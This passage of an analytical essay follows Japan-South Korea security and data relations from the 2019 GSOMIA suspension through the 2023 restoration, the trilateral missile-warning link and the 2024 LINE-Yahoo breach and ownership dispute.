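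American pressure may not fully explain the reversal. It began in August and had no visible effect for almost three months. Rinna (2019), in *Six Hours to Midnight*, notes reports that Esper's appeals had gone unheeded, and cites the South Korean scholar Park Won-gon, who thought Seoul would find it difficult to reverse its position even under pressure. Washington also got less than it asked for, since Schriver had called on South Korea to renew the agreement and Seoul only suspended its notice. Japan's willingness to reopen the trade talks probably mattered too, because it gave Moon something to announce. The American pressure and the Japanese offer both culminated in the final week, so the public record does not show whether either would have been enough alone.

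American pressure also cannot explain the notice, which Seoul gave despite warnings from Washington. Easley argues in *Clarifying Challenges and Maintaining Trust in the Seoul-Washington Alliance* that the United States paid too little attention to the historical and radar disputes as they grew, and then had to compensate with heavy pressure. That earlier neglect may have encouraged Seoul to expect that Washington would protest briefly and move on.

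### Fear of abandonment

Cha's theory of quasi-alliances, set out in 2000, starts from two fears. A state that fears abandonment, or being left without its partner's help, shows more commitment in the hope that the partner will do the same. A state that fears entrapment, or being drawn into its partner's quarrels, shows less. The reliability of a great power on which both countries depend also matters. If Japan and South Korea both doubt the United States, the theory predicts that they will move closer together despite their history.

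*Quasi-Alliance at Play* (Aini and Kurniawan, 2021) applies quasi-alliance theory to the events of 2019. It concludes that South Korea stayed in GSOMIA because it feared losing Japan's support, and that doubts about Washington strengthened this fear.

| Factor | Aini and Kurniawan's evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Threat from outside | North Korea kept its nuclear weapons, talks had stalled, and China and Russia were moving closer to it | All of this was already true when Seoul gave notice |
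| Lack of other partners | An ally of the United States could not turn to China or Russia | This did not change between August and November |
| Limited strength of its own | Japan's economy was about three times the size of South Korea's | Japan was the partner; the main threat was North Korea, whose economy was far smaller |
| Partner's softness towards the enemy | In March 2019 Japan did not help submit the usual UN human-rights motion against North Korea | Moon was seeking closer ties with North Korea himself |
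| Doubts about the shared ally | Trump demanded $4.7 billion for American troops, and officials discussed reducing them | This suggests a fear of losing American support more than Japanese |

The evidence on the North Korean threat is weaker than Aini and Kurniawan suggest. They quote Moon's warning about a "red line", but he gave it in 2017, before his summits with Kim Jong-un. In August 2019 Chung told a legislator that the North's recent missile tests were "not a significant threat", according to The Asan Forum's *Country Report* (2019). He may have been trying to protect the talks with Pyongyang, and other officials were probably more worried. Still, one would not expect a government to say this if fear of North Korea was driving it towards Japan.

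The argument about South Korea's economic weakness has some merit in another form. South Korean chipmakers needed Japanese materials, so a longer quarrel would have been expensive. That was a reason to settle the trade dispute, but it has little to do with whether Japan would help in a war.

Doubts about the United States are the strongest part of the argument, because the demand for more money and the failed talks in November raised the stakes just before the reversal. These doubts might have led South Korea to turn to Japan as insurance against an American withdrawal, as Cha's theory predicts, or to keep the pact to please Washington and make withdrawal less likely. The second motive fits better. If Seoul wanted insurance, it should have tried to improve relations with Japan. Instead it kept the pact on the narrowest terms it could find, and two days later Chung said he would like to tell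 Japan "try me", as Asia News Network's *Top Seoul official warns Japan against provocations over trade, GSOMIA* (2019) reported.

The theory is also hard to refute. Cha lists five ways a state may respond to fear of abandonment: it can build up its own forces, look for other allies, show its partner more commitment, placate the enemy, or pretend to leave in order to win more support. Aini and Kurniawan treat the notice as a pretended exit and the reversal as a show of commitment, so they count two opposite acts as evidence of the same fear. If Seoul had let the pact lapse and bought more weapons, the theory could have explained that too, as a state building up its own forces.

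A fair test of the theory would require specifying in advance when a frightened state will bluff and when it will draw closer. It could also use evidence of fear other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain, such as records of the National Security Council's discussions on 21 and 22 November. Without either, the theory is more useful for identifying what South Korea had reason to worry about than for explaining its actions.

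Entrapment deserves more attention than Aini and Kurniawan give it. Rinna argues that Washington increasingly saw cooperation among the three countries as part of its strategy against China, whereas South Korea wanted protection from North Korea and decent relations with Beijing. FDD's *Seoul’s Temporary Adherence to Intelligence Pact Risks Emboldening China* (2019) notes that Seoul had assured China in 2017 that it would not join a three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. A government with these concerns would find GSOMIA easier to give up. But Seoul had the same concerns in 2017 and 2018, when it kept the pact, and Rinna does not think that direct Chinese pressure led it to give notice. Fear of entrapment may have made Seoul value GSOMIA less without determining when it would use the pact against Japan.

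On balance, the South Korean government appears to have given notice to punish Japan for its export controls. It had never liked the pact and expected voters to approve of the move. It then reversed course mainly because the notice harmed its alliance with the United States more than it had expected. Japan's offer of talks made the reversal easier to defend. This account doesn't depend on hidden motives, though internal records could still disprove it.

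### What the reversal cost each side

South Korea's losses were the most visible. It had demanded that Japan lift its controls but settled for talks about them, and also paused its trade complaint. The Yomiuri Shimbun reported that Moon's government was facing criticism at home for one-sided concessions. Seoul had also damaged its standing in Washington, where, Botto writes, officials took the planned termination as a slap in the face. Mathew Ha, writing for FDD, thought the conditional terms still raised doubts about Seoul's long-term commitment to the American-led order in Asia. A second threat to leave would also carry less weight, since Japan now had reason to expect the Americans to intervene again.

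Japan kept both its export controls and the pact. Kafura's *Japanese Public Glad to See GSOMIA Stay In Place* reports that 66 percent of Japanese respondents to a Kyodo News poll on 23 and 24 November said they were relieved. But Japan had accepted a weaker form of the agreement, since South Korea now claimed that it could leave on any day instead of once a year. Miyake warned that Japan had been lucky in its use of American pressure and might not be able to repeat it if the forced-labour dispute worsened. Yet in a JNN poll two weeks later, 67 percent saw no urgent need for concessions to improve relations.

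The State Department said the decision sent a "positive message" that allies could work through their disputes, Arab News reported. Washington had saved the pact but lost some goodwill in South Korea, where some people saw its public demands as disrespectful to an ally. Botto adds that by stepping in only after South Korea gave notice, the United States strengthened a long-held belief among South Koreans that it favours Japan. Quiet mediation in July might have preserved more goodwill, though neither Seoul nor Tokyo had shown much interest in compromise by then.

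Export-control officials from Japan and South Korea met in December 2019 and March 2020, but Japan did not lift the controls. In June 2020 South Korea revived its World Trade Organization complaint because Japan had offered no solution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Keizansho Urges "Korea to Stop WTO Complaints*. Japan's trade minister called the move "deeply regrettable" and said it undermined the talks (METI, 2020). South Korea had withdrawn one of its two November concessions but left its notice to end GSOMIA suspended.

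## Suspension, restoration and direct missile-warning links, 2019 to 2024

GSOMIA stayed in force after 22 November 2019, but it was unclear on what terms. Seoul had sent Tokyo a diplomatic note in August giving notice of termination and another in November suspending that notice. It maintained that it could lift the suspension on any day of the year, although the agreement allows a party to leave only once a year, on ninety days' notice.

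### A notice that was neither live nor withdrawn

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which South Korea ratified in 1977 and Japan joined in 1981, sets the general rules for ending treaties. Article 54 allows a state to leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent (FCDO 1980). Article 68 lets a government revoke a notice of termination "at any time before it takes effect", without the other side's permission, so it is worth negotiating during the notice period.

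South Korea could therefore have withdrawn its notice on the evening of 22 November without asking Japan. The pact would then have renewed for a year, and Seoul would have had to wait until the following August to give notice again. Seoul wanted to keep both the pact and the notice, and the Convention has no rule for that. Article 57 covers suspension, in which the parties temporarily stop carrying out a treaty, but Japan and South Korea continued to carry out GSOMIA.

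The suspension can be read as a revocation. If the August notice had still been in force on 23 November, the pact should have ended that day. Since it did not, the notice had presumably lost its force, leaving Seoul with only the ordinary yearly exit.

Seoul interpreted the notice as still valid and able to take effect later, but it is unclear how much warning Japan would have received. South Korea had suspended the notice with six hours left, so taken literally, reactivating it would have ended the pact six hours later. That would not have given Japan time to negotiate or make other arrangements, which is the purpose of the 90-day notice period.

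Seoul's claim is strongest if Japan agreed to it. The text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs allows the parties to amend GSOMIA at any time "by mutual written consent". In 2019 the Blue House mentioned only Japan's "understanding". Terrence Matsuo reported for the Korea Economic Institute of America that by August 2020 South Korea's foreign ministry was claiming both sides had confirmed Seoul's right to reactivate the notice at any time. Neither government has published a document in which Japan accepts this. An unwritten understanding might have made it awkward for Tokyo to object, but it would not amend the agreement, which requires written consent.

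The revocation reading seems the better law, though no court was ever likely to rule on it, since GSOMIA leaves disputes to consultation.

South Korean officials themselves described the pact's status inconsistently. The English version of the Ministry of National Defense's 2020 white paper refers to a right to suspend GSOMIA at any time, rather than a right to end it. In March 2023 a defence official told Yang that the two countries would have to "re-conclude" the pact, as if it had already expired.

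### How Japan responded

Japan treated the pact as fully in force and avoided arguing about Seoul's claim that it could end the pact at any time. In August 2020, South Korea's foreign ministry spokesman said the idea of extending the pact every year "no longer applies". When the date for giving notice passed on the 24th, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, said only that the two countries needed to operate the agreement stably, according to Lim's *Drifting GSOMIA, South Korea "Ready to Terminate Anytime"*. Japan's foreign minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, used almost the same words in June 2022 and added that Japan would share information under the pact as needed, according to Jeong's *South Korea's Hope for GSOMIA Normalization*. This was probably the safest course for Tokyo, because accepting the claim would have conceded a weaker agreement, and disputing it might have provoked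 Seoul into ending the pact.

South Korea repeatedly raised the possibility of termination in 2020. Its foreign ministry reminded Japan in February that the suspension of the termination notice was provisional, Asia Economy reported. It brought up termination again in June, when South Korea revived its trade complaint, according to Asia Economy's *The Government Pulls Out the GSOMIA Card... Shifts from Defensive to Offensive*. In August it told the National Assembly in writing that it would "carefully review" whether to reactivate the notice.

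The August warning was the most serious, because a South Korean court had begun the process of selling the shares seized from Nippon Steel. Japan said "all options" were open if the sale went ahead, and unnamed sources mentioned tariffs, visa restrictions and recalling the ambassador. Some analysts thought Seoul might answer any retaliation by ending GSOMIA. Nippon Steel appealed, the sale stalled and neither government acted. Brad Glosserman of Tama University in Japan told Matsuo that Seoul kept the threat because it had few others, but that carrying it out would convince Japan that South Korea could not be trusted. Ending the pact would also have meant another confrontation with Washington.

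### A new president and more missiles

Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative former prosecutor, won the March 2022 presidential election by less than one percentage point and took office in May. North Korea fired more than 70 missiles that year, according to Stars and Stripes (2023), far more than in any earlier year. One of them flew over northern Japan in October.

Military contacts resumed fairly quickly. In August 2022 the American, Japanese and South Korean navies practised tracking a ballistic missile off Hawaii and shared tactical data under a trilateral agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., Republic of Korea, and Japan Participate in Missile Defense Exercise* (2022). In November a South Korean ship joined a Japanese fleet review for the first time since 2015. The Asia Business Daily noted that the ship's crew would have to salute a flagship flying the Rising Sun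 flag, which many Koreans associate with colonial rule.

Yet Yoon left the GSOMIA notice in place for ten months, although he could have withdrawn it just by sending Japan a letter. His foreign minister, Park Jin, said in June 2022 that he wanted the pact back to normal as soon as possible "along with the improvement of Korea-Japan relations". In practice, Yoon waited for a settlement on forced labour before restoring the pact, even though North Korea's missiles gave him a good reason to restore it.

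### The foundation plan

On 6 March 2023 Park Jin announced that a South Korean public foundation for victims of wartime mobilisation would pay the plaintiffs who had won in the Supreme Court in 2018. The government counted 15 victims under those judgments, three of them still alive. The money would come from voluntary donations, at first from South Korean companies that had benefited from Japan's payments under the 1965 settlement. The steelmaker POSCO, which had used some of the Japanese money to build its first mill, gave 4 billion won (about $3 million). POSCO was also Nippon Steel's partner in the joint venture whose shares the plaintiffs had seized.

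Under the plan, the foundation would pay the companies' debts, which would remove the need to sell their property. The South Korean courts' view of colonial rule would stand, and Japan could continue to insist that its companies owed nothing. Seoul had proposed in 2019 that companies from both countries pay, and Japan had refused. The new plan dropped the Japanese contribution, so Yoon accepted what Tokyo had wanted on the main point. He also said his government was not considering asking the Japanese companies to repay the foundation.

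Japan offered little in return. Hayashi said his government upheld earlier cabinets' statements on history, including a 1998 declaration of remorse for colonial rule, but he did not issue a new apology. Business federations in the two countries set up a fund for joint projects such as student exchanges. When Prime Minister Kishida visited Seoul in May, he said his heart ached for people who had suffered, and described this as a personal feeling.

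The plan was unpopular in South Korea, where Gallup Korea found 59 percent against it and 35 percent in favour. Lee Jae-myung, then leader of the opposition Democratic Party, called it a national humiliation. All three survivors at first refused the money. They wanted an apology and payment from the companies that had used their labour, which a South Korean foundation could not provide.

Many families nevertheless accepted, and by mid-April the foundation had paid the relatives of ten victims. In July it tried to deposit the remaining money with the courts, which would have let it treat the debts as settled, but court officials rejected the deposits because the plaintiffs objected. One survivor had accepted by then, and the foundation paid the other two in October 2024, although a son of one of them disputed that his father had agreed.

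The plan also had to cover new judgments. South Korean courts ruled against Japanese companies again in December 2023 and January 2024, and in February a plaintiff received money that the shipbuilder Hitachi Zosen had deposited with a court. Japan protested against the rulings and the payment but still favoured the foundation plan, as the South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that April. But the foundation relied on voluntary donations from companies, so each new ruling gave it more to pay without assured funds. The plan removed the immediate danger of a forced sale but did not prevent the dispute from returning.

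### The Tokyo summit and the withdrawal of both notes

Ten days after the announcement, Yoon flew to Tokyo for the first visit by a South Korean president solely for talks with Japan since 2011. Just before the summit, the two trade ministries announced that Japan would lift its controls on the three chipmaking and display materials. South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization, according to Pacific Forum. South Korea restored Japan to its whitelist in April, and Japan did the same for South Korea in July.

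Yoon told reporters after the summit that he had "pronounced the complete normalization" of GSOMIA, Ji reported in *Yoon says will ‘completely normalize’ military intelligence-sharing pact* (2023). On 21 March the foreign ministry informed Japan in writing that it was withdrawing both 2019 notes, according to Asia Economy's *Complete Normalization of 'Korea-Japan GSOMIA'... All Public Notices from Moon Era Withdrawn*. It had to withdraw both because cancelling only the November note would have revived the August notice. A ministry official said the step removed "institutional uncertainties".

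The two governments did not change the agreement. The week before, Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University, had argued in Yang's article for a longer term and for sharing information on more than North Korean missiles. A longer term would have required a written amendment and new approval in both capitals, at a time when most South Koreans opposed the foundation plan. Yoon took the quicker course of restoring the 2016 terms in full, which needed no vote in the National Assembly. Those terms included the yearly opportunity to leave that Moon had used in 2019.

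### Camp David

Yoon, Kishida and President Joe Biden met on 18 August 2023 at Camp David, the American presidential retreat. Leaders of the three countries had previously met only on the margins of larger gatherings. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea* (2023), the three men promised annual meetings of leaders, foreign ministers, defence ministers and national security advisers, as well as annual military exercises. They also promised to share missile-warning data in real time by the end of the year.

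The economic promises concerned some of the same issues as the 2019 dispute. The leaders agreed to cooperate on export controls and on protecting advanced technology from theft, and to test a system for warning each other of supply chain disruptions. They listed artificial intelligence among several fields for cooperation, but did not announce a shared programme or budget for it.

In a separate document, the White House's *Joint Statement—Commitment to Consult* (2023), the leaders committed their governments to consult quickly about threats that affected all three. They kept the freedom to act on their own and specified that the commitment was "not intended to give rise to rights or obligations" in international or domestic law. A later government could therefore decline to consult without breaking a treaty.

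### How the missile-warning link works

The three countries turned on the real-time link on 19 December 2023, the day after North Korea tested an intercontinental missile for the fifth time that year. Until then the United States had exchanged warning data with South Korea and with Japan over separate networks, so neither ally received the other's data live.

Yang, in *South Korea, US, and Japan to Share North Korean Missile Information*, reports that the new system joined the two networks at a control centre in Hawaii under US Indo-Pacific Command. Japanese and South Korean radars are still not connected to each other. Yang, in *South Korea-US-Japan, Countdown to Establishing North Korea Missile Intelligence System*, explains that the data travels through the United States because it is allied with both countries, which are not allied with each other. The legal basis for the system is TISA,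 not GSOMIA.

Yang described the route in *The Key to Korea-US-Japan Intelligence Exchange is 'Real-Time'* while the governments were still planning it. If North Korea launches a missile eastward from near Pyongyang, a South Korean ground radar or Aegis destroyer detects it early in its climb and reports to South Korea's missile-operations centre. That centre is linked to its American counterpart in South Korea, which also receives data from American satellites and aircraft. The warning then goes to Indo-Pacific Command, to the headquarters of American forces in Japan and finally to Japan's Self-Defense Forces. When Japanese radars pick up the missile, their data travels back along the same route to Seoul.

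TISA originally required South Korea's approval before the Pentagon passed its information to Japan. Officials could hardly approve each item during a ten-minute missile flight, so South Korea has presumably approved the sharing of missile-warning data in advance. The data cover the launch point, the direction and speed of flight, and the expected point of impact. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-United States-Republic of Korea Trilateral Ministerial Joint Press Statement* (2023) described the sharing as "continuous and persistent", whereas GSOMIA had carried fewer than two exchanges a month in 2022.

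Combining South Korean and Japanese sensor data improves the estimate of where a missile will land. For a short-range ballistic missile, range is roughly proportional to the square of its speed when the engine stops. A 1 percent error in measuring that speed therefore moves the predicted impact point by about 2 percent of the range, or 20 km for a missile that flies 1,000 km. South Korean sensors can supply the first estimate, and Japanese sensors can correct it as the missile approaches. The correction matters even more for missiles that manoeuvre on the way down, because their landing point is harder to predict from their early flight.

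South Korea's defence ministry limited the data it would share partly to avoid the old accusation that it was joining an American missile-defence network, which China opposes. In May 2023 it said that it would share "warning information" but not detection and tracking data or information for shooting missiles down. The distinction is less clear than the ministry suggested, because an expected impact point comes from tracking the missile, and South Korea's defence minister, Shin Won-sik, later said that the three countries would share flight paths too. Dominguez reported in *Japan, U.S. and South Korea to share missile-warning data from next month* (2023) that James Schoff, by then at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation USA, expected the link to make missile defence more accurate. Still, helping a radar crew know where to look is some way short of sharing a system for firing interceptors.

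The link did not depend on restoring GSOMIA. The leaders had promised real-time sharing at Phnom Penh in November 2022, when South Korea's notice to terminate GSOMIA was still suspended, and TISA had been available throughout. GSOMIA remained the only direct route for other secrets, but the new link took over missile warning, the need GSOMIA's supporters had cited most often. A future South Korean government could drop GSOMIA and tell voters, more plausibly than the Blue House could in 2019, that missile warnings would continue through Washington.

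### The framework and secretariat of 2024

The three defence ministers also adopted a multi-year exercise plan, according to the *United States-Japan-Republic of Korea Trilateral Ministerial Joint Press Statement* (2023) published by Japan's Ministry of Defense. The first Freedom Edge exercise took place in June 2024 and combined air, sea and cyber operations. On 28 July the ministers signed a memorandum in Tokyo on a Trilateral Security Cooperation Framework. It brought regular policy talks, information sharing, exercises and defence exchanges under one document. Shin was the first South Korean defence minister to visit Japan in 15 years.

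In August, on the anniversary of the Camp David summit, the leaders called its principles "our roadmap for unprecedented cooperation", according to the text in Asia Economy's *1st Anniversary of the 'Camp David Summit' Joint Statement by South Korea*. Kishida had already announced that he would step down, and Biden had withdrawn from the American election. On 15 November Biden, Yoon and Japan's new prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, announced a permanent secretariat. It opened five days later at the foreign ministry in Seoul, with a director's post that would rotate every two years, starting with South Korea. The secretariat's job was to coordinate the many meetings and follow up on their promises, but it had no power to make any of the three governments keep them.

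### What a later government could undo

GSOMIA was the only one of these instruments with the force of a treaty.

| Instrument | Legally binding? | How a government could stop taking part |
|---|---|---|
| GSOMIA, restored March 2023 | Yes | Written notice ninety days before the yearly renewal |
| Camp David commitments, August 2023 | No | Decline to meet or consult |
| Missile-warning link, December 2023 | No, it rests on TISA | Notify the other two, with no minimum period |
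| Security framework, July 2024 | No | Stop holding the talks and exercises |
| Secretariat, November 2024 | No | Withdraw staff and money |

Supporters expected habit and usefulness to sustain cooperation more than law would. Masashi Murano of the Hudson Institute told Dominguez that, without institutions, cooperation would "return to zero" whenever a government changed, but that once in place it would be hard to break. In *Explainer-US, Asian allies launch system to track North Korea missiles in real-time*, Choi reported that Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar case for the warning link.

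The argument is fairly strong for the link. Few voters would have missed the occasional exchanges that South Korea was giving up in 2019. A government that cut off the live data would lose something its forces use at every missile launch, and would have to explain itself after the next one. It would also withhold data from an American command, so cutting the link would be a poor way to punish Japan alone. The argument is much weaker for the meetings and the secretariat. Leaders can let these lapse by not arranging the next session, and nobody would immediately be visibly less safe.

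The restoration depended heavily on Yoon, who accepted a compensation plan without Japanese money against the wishes of most voters. Lee Jae-myung, who had lost to Yoon by less than one percentage point, condemned the plan and would probably not have proposed it in 2023, though he kept the pact when he became president in 2025. Kishida's willingness to lift the export controls and American encouragement also mattered, and the missile launches would have put pressure on any South Korean president.

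Yoon did little to win the opposition's support. Like Park Geun-hye in 2016, he relied on powers that did not require the National Assembly's consent. On 3 December 2024, less than two weeks after the secretariat opened, he declared martial law. The opposition's first motion to impeach him listed his "bizarre" Japan-centred foreign policy among its charges. That motion failed on 7 December for lack of a quorum, and the opposition dropped the charge from the motion that passed a week later.

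## The LINE–Yahoo dispute over data and ownership

LINE is Japan's dominant messaging service, and in 2023 the South Korean internet company Naver indirectly owned about a third of it. Attackers first broke into LINE's systems that September, four weeks after the Camp David summit, and in October they got in through Naver's systems. The following spring, Japan's communications ministry asked LINE's operator, LY Corporation, to review its capital ties with Naver, and many South Koreans concluded that Japan was trying to take the company away from its Korean owner. The two governments had restored GSOMIA a year earlier and were on their best terms in years, so the dispute helps show how far their new trust extended beyond military matters.

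### Who owned LINE and who ran it

Naver's Japanese subsidiary launched LINE in 2011. In 2021 Naver put LINE into a joint venture with SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms group that controlled the web portal Yahoo Japan. SoftBank (2021) announced that the holding company would be called A Holdings. LINE and Yahoo Japan merged into LY Corporation in October 2023, while the attackers still had access to LINE's network. In 2024 A Holdings owned 64.5 percent of LY, and SoftBank and Naver each owned half of A Holdings, according to The Korea Times (2024). Naver therefore indirectly owned about 32 percent of LY.

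SoftBank and Naver each owned half of A Holdings, but SoftBank had more control. Asia Business Daily's *SoftBank with 50% Stake Announces Line Yahoo and Parent Company Subsidiaries* reported that, by agreement between the two companies, SoftBank had counted A Holdings as a subsidiary since 2021, while Naver recorded its half as an investment in an affiliate. Still, SoftBank could not outvote Naver, and Naver had much more influence over LINE's technology. LINE had used Naver's computing platform since it was a Naver subsidiary, and it still paid Naver Cloud, which Naver wholly owned, to build and run its servers.

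### How the attackers got in

According to the communications ministry's letter of 5 March 2024, the attack began at a company that did security maintenance for both Naver Cloud and LY. Malware infected an employee's computer and spread to Naver Cloud's directory server, the machine that manages an organisation's users and computers. The attackers gained administrator rights on that server and found login details for LY's directory server. LINE's network accepted nearly all traffic from Naver Cloud, so the attackers could use those details to enter LINE's servers. The letter adds that nobody could establish the exact route, partly because LY had left its security to others.

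LINE's own defences were weak. The company shared a login system with Naver, so Naver Cloud stored the IDs and passwords of LINE's employees. Important internal systems required only an ID and a password, and LINE had no adequate tool for detecting an intruder who used valid ones.

LY Corporation's *Notice and apology regarding information leakage due to unauthorized access* (2023) dates the first intrusion to 14 September and the entry through Naver Cloud to 9 October. LY's security team noticed suspicious activity on 17 October. Ten days later, it concluded that outsiders were probably responsible, then reset passwords and began cutting the connections from Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud had noticed nothing until LY told it. LY informed its users on 27 November and finished counting the affected records in February.

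| Whose data | Records | What they included |
|---|---|---|
| LINE users | 302,980 | 130,192 records of Japanese users; 22,239 records concerned communications between users |
| Business partners | 86,211 | Almost all were email addresses |
| Employees and other staff | 130,315 | Names, staff numbers, email addresses and portraits; 20,938 were accounts at Naver and its group companies |

The attackers did not obtain bank details, credit card numbers or the text of LINE chats. The totals include estimates and data that may not have leaked. The ministry counted communications data on servers that the attackers had entered, even without signs that they had downloaded it. The leak was fairly small for a service with tens of millions of users. The ministry worried more about the access that had made it possible, since any serious intrusion at Naver could have reached LINE the same way.

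GSOMIA did not apply to commercial breaches, but an arrangement like it would have exposed less data. Under the pact, a careless recipient can leak only what the other government chose to send. LINE and Naver had connected their networks, so Naver's lapse exposed data that LINE had never meant to send.

### The ministry's two letters

Administrative guidance is a formal request from a Japanese ministry. It is not legally binding, but regulated companies rarely ignore it. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had already issued guidance about LINE's safeguards in April 2021. *Guidance to LINE Corporation* (2021) found that unauthorised parties could reach users' data on a server in Japan. On 30 August 2023, two weeks before the attack began, the ministry reprimanded Yahoo Japan for the way it had supplied search data to Naver in a trial (*Administrative guidance to Yahoo Japan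 Corporation*, 2023).

In its letter of 5 March 2024, the ministry told LY to separate its network and login systems from Naver's, monitor its own security and supervise its contractors properly. It also raised concerns about ownership. Naver was LY's contractor, so LY was supposed to check its work and demand improvements, but Naver also owned half of LY's parent company. The ministry thought this made it hard for LY to be strict, and that technical separation alone would not solve the problem.

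The ministry therefore asked LY to press its parent companies to consider changes in management, adding in parentheses that these should include a review of the capital relationship that gave a contractor considerable control over LY. The letter contained no request that Naver sell anything. The ministry's English summary, *Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Protection of secrecy of communications and Cyber Security* (2024), omits the request about capital and mentions only security governance "throughout the group, including the parent company". This omission could easily have made South Korean readers more suspicious once they learned what the Japanese text contained.

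LY replied on 1 April that it had asked A Holdings to review the capital relationship and expected to need until December 2026 to separate its overseas subsidiaries' login systems from Naver's. In a second letter on 16 April, the ministry complained that full separation was more than two years away and that, on capital, LY had reported only that it had made a request. It told LY to have the whole group examine the matter quickly and to report specific results by 1 July.

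### A security problem or a forced sale

Japan had good grounds for demanding separation. The second letter noted that most Japanese people used LINE every day and that local governments and other public bodies used it too. When asked by the ministry to explain the breach, LY missed deadlines and gave unclear answers, apparently because Naver held many of the access logs. A country would have reason to worry about this even if the supplier were domestic. The privacy regulator also told LY to correct technical and organisational failings, as LY Corporation's *3月28日付個人情報保護委員会からの勧告および報告の求めに対する報告書（概要）* (2024) records.

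The case for changing the ownership was weaker. In March 2024 LY signed a memorandum giving it the right to audit Naver Cloud, and by the end of June it had confirmed that Naver Cloud had made the corrections LY requested. Naver still owned half of A Holdings during this period, so its shareholding did not make supervision impossible. But the ministry was watching LY closely, and LY might have been less demanding once that scrutiny ended.

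South Korean critics compared LY's treatment with that of NTT Docomo, Japan's largest mobile carrier. Docomo had leaked about 6 million records, more than ten times as many as LY, and the authorities accepted its own plan for preventing another leak, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan, Harsh on Line Yahoo for Data Leaks... Lenient with Domestic Companies*. The comparison supports the charge of discrimination, but the number of records is a poor measure of how seriously a regulator should take a breach. The ministry objected mainly to Naver's position as both owner and supplier.

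South Koreans also had reason to ask who would benefit. SoftBank needed only a small part of Naver's half of A Holdings to gain a majority. On 9 May it confirmed that it was discussing a purchase, according to Asia Business Daily's *Line Yahoo Stake Negotiations Keep Various Possibilities Open*. A request that the ministry made on security grounds could thus have given a Japanese company full control of a business that its South Korean partner had created. South Koreans had made a similar complaint in 2019, when Japan cited security to justify export controls that they saw as retaliation.

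### The reaction in Seoul

President Yoon's government was slow to object in public. On 30 April the presidential office said only that it was consulting closely with Naver. A week later the science and ICT minister, Lee Jong-ho, said his priority was to keep South Korean companies from being disadvantaged when they invested abroad. The opposition was much blunter. Its leader, Lee Jae-myung, pointed out that Takeaki Matsumoto, the Japanese communications minister, was a descendant of Ito Hirobumi, Japan's first resident-general in Korea. Lee wrote that Ito had seized Korea's territory and that his descendant was now seizing its "cyber territory".

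Asia Business Daily's *Not a Matter of Management Rights* reported that Matsumoto responded on 10 May that the ministry had not acted "from the perspective of management rights". Five days later Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said that the important thing was proper supervision of the contractor, and that Tokyo had explained this to Seoul. These statements made a change of ownership sound like one possible way to improve security, although the April letter had specifically asked for progress on that change.

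Seoul's position was complicated because Naver had not ruled out a sale. When the presidential office urged the company to keep its shares, Naver repeated that it would prioritize its medium- to long-term corporate value, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Urges No Sale of Line... Naver Contemplates Global Business Restructuring*. The government could object to Japan forcing a sale, but it could hardly forbid Naver to accept a good price. Making the dispute a national cause was also risky, since Naver might later sell willingly.

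Yoon raised the subject with Prime Minister Kishida in Seoul on 26 May. He said he understood that Japan was not demanding a sale, and said the two governments should keep the matter from becoming a diplomatic problem. Kishida described the guidance as a request to review security. Both leaders could then treat ownership as a matter for the companies.

At the 1 July deadline, LY reported that SoftBank and Naver both considered it difficult to move capital in the short term but would keep talking, according to The Korea Times (2024). Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, told a parliamentary committee the next day that the company would not sell in the short term. Matsumoto said his ministry would examine the report "from the perspective of preventing recurrence", Asia Economy reported. He did not set a new deadline for a change in ownership.

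Military cooperation continued throughout. The two defence ministers closed the radar dispute on 1 June, six days after Yoon met Kishida, and the first Freedom Edge exercise followed later that month. Good relations between the leaders probably helped, since Yoon had staked much of his foreign policy on Japan and did not much want to use GSOMIA as leverage. But those relations had not prevented the LINE dispute. The letters came from telecoms regulators applying a domestic law to a company they had warned before, and they might well have sent them whoever was in office in Seoul. Because LINE and Naver shared so much infrastructure, an infected computer at a contractor led within months to an argument over which country should control the service.

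### Separation without a sale

LY moved its systems away from Naver faster than it had first planned. It brought the final date for separating them forward by nine months, from December to March 2026. LY Corporation's *Measures to Prevent Recurrence in Accordance with MIC’s Administrative Guidance* records the main steps:

- In October 2024 a team in Japan took over the first stage of security monitoring from Naver Cloud, and LY finished adding a second login check to all its employees' internal systems.
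- By March 2025 LY had separated its own systems, except those holding accounting and tax data, which followed in June.
- In December 2025 it stopped paying Naver to plan and develop services for its Japanese business, apart from some existing collaborations.
- By March 2026 its subsidiaries in Japan and abroad had separated their systems too, and in June LY deleted the last leftover data.

LY still uses Naver products available to the general public, pays Naver for some work overseas, and works with affiliates that are also Naver subsidiaries. LY submitted its final reports to the ministry and the privacy regulator on 15 July 2026.

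Naver's influence inside LY had already shrunk. In June 2024 shareholders approved an all-Japanese board that no longer included Shin Jung-ho, the executive known as the "father of LINE", according to Asia Business Daily's *Line Yahoo "Accelerates System Separation"... Speeding Up 'Erasing Naver'*. SoftBank's links with LY have since grown closer. LY's chief executive, Takeshi Idezawa, joined SoftBank's board in June 2026.

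Yet Naver never sold its half of A Holdings. LY Corporation's *Matters Concerning Controlling Shareholder, Etc* (2026) shows that on 31 March 2026 Naver and SoftBank still had equal votes in A Holdings, which held 62.4 percent of the votes in LY. That percentage was slightly lower than in 2024, after A Holdings sold some shares back to LY for about 94 billion yen. Investment also continued from Japan into South Korea. *LY Corp. subsidiary becomes largest shareholder of Kakao Games* (Yu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an LY-backed investment vehicle became the largest shareholder in the South Korean company, with 33.43 percent.

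This outcome counts against the strongest version of the South Korean charge. A government determined to force Naver out would probably have pressed harder after July 2024. Even so, Japanese officials may have hoped for a sale and given up when they saw the reaction in Seoul. The outcome also weakens the ministry's original argument, because LY achieved the separation the ministry wanted while Naver kept its shares.

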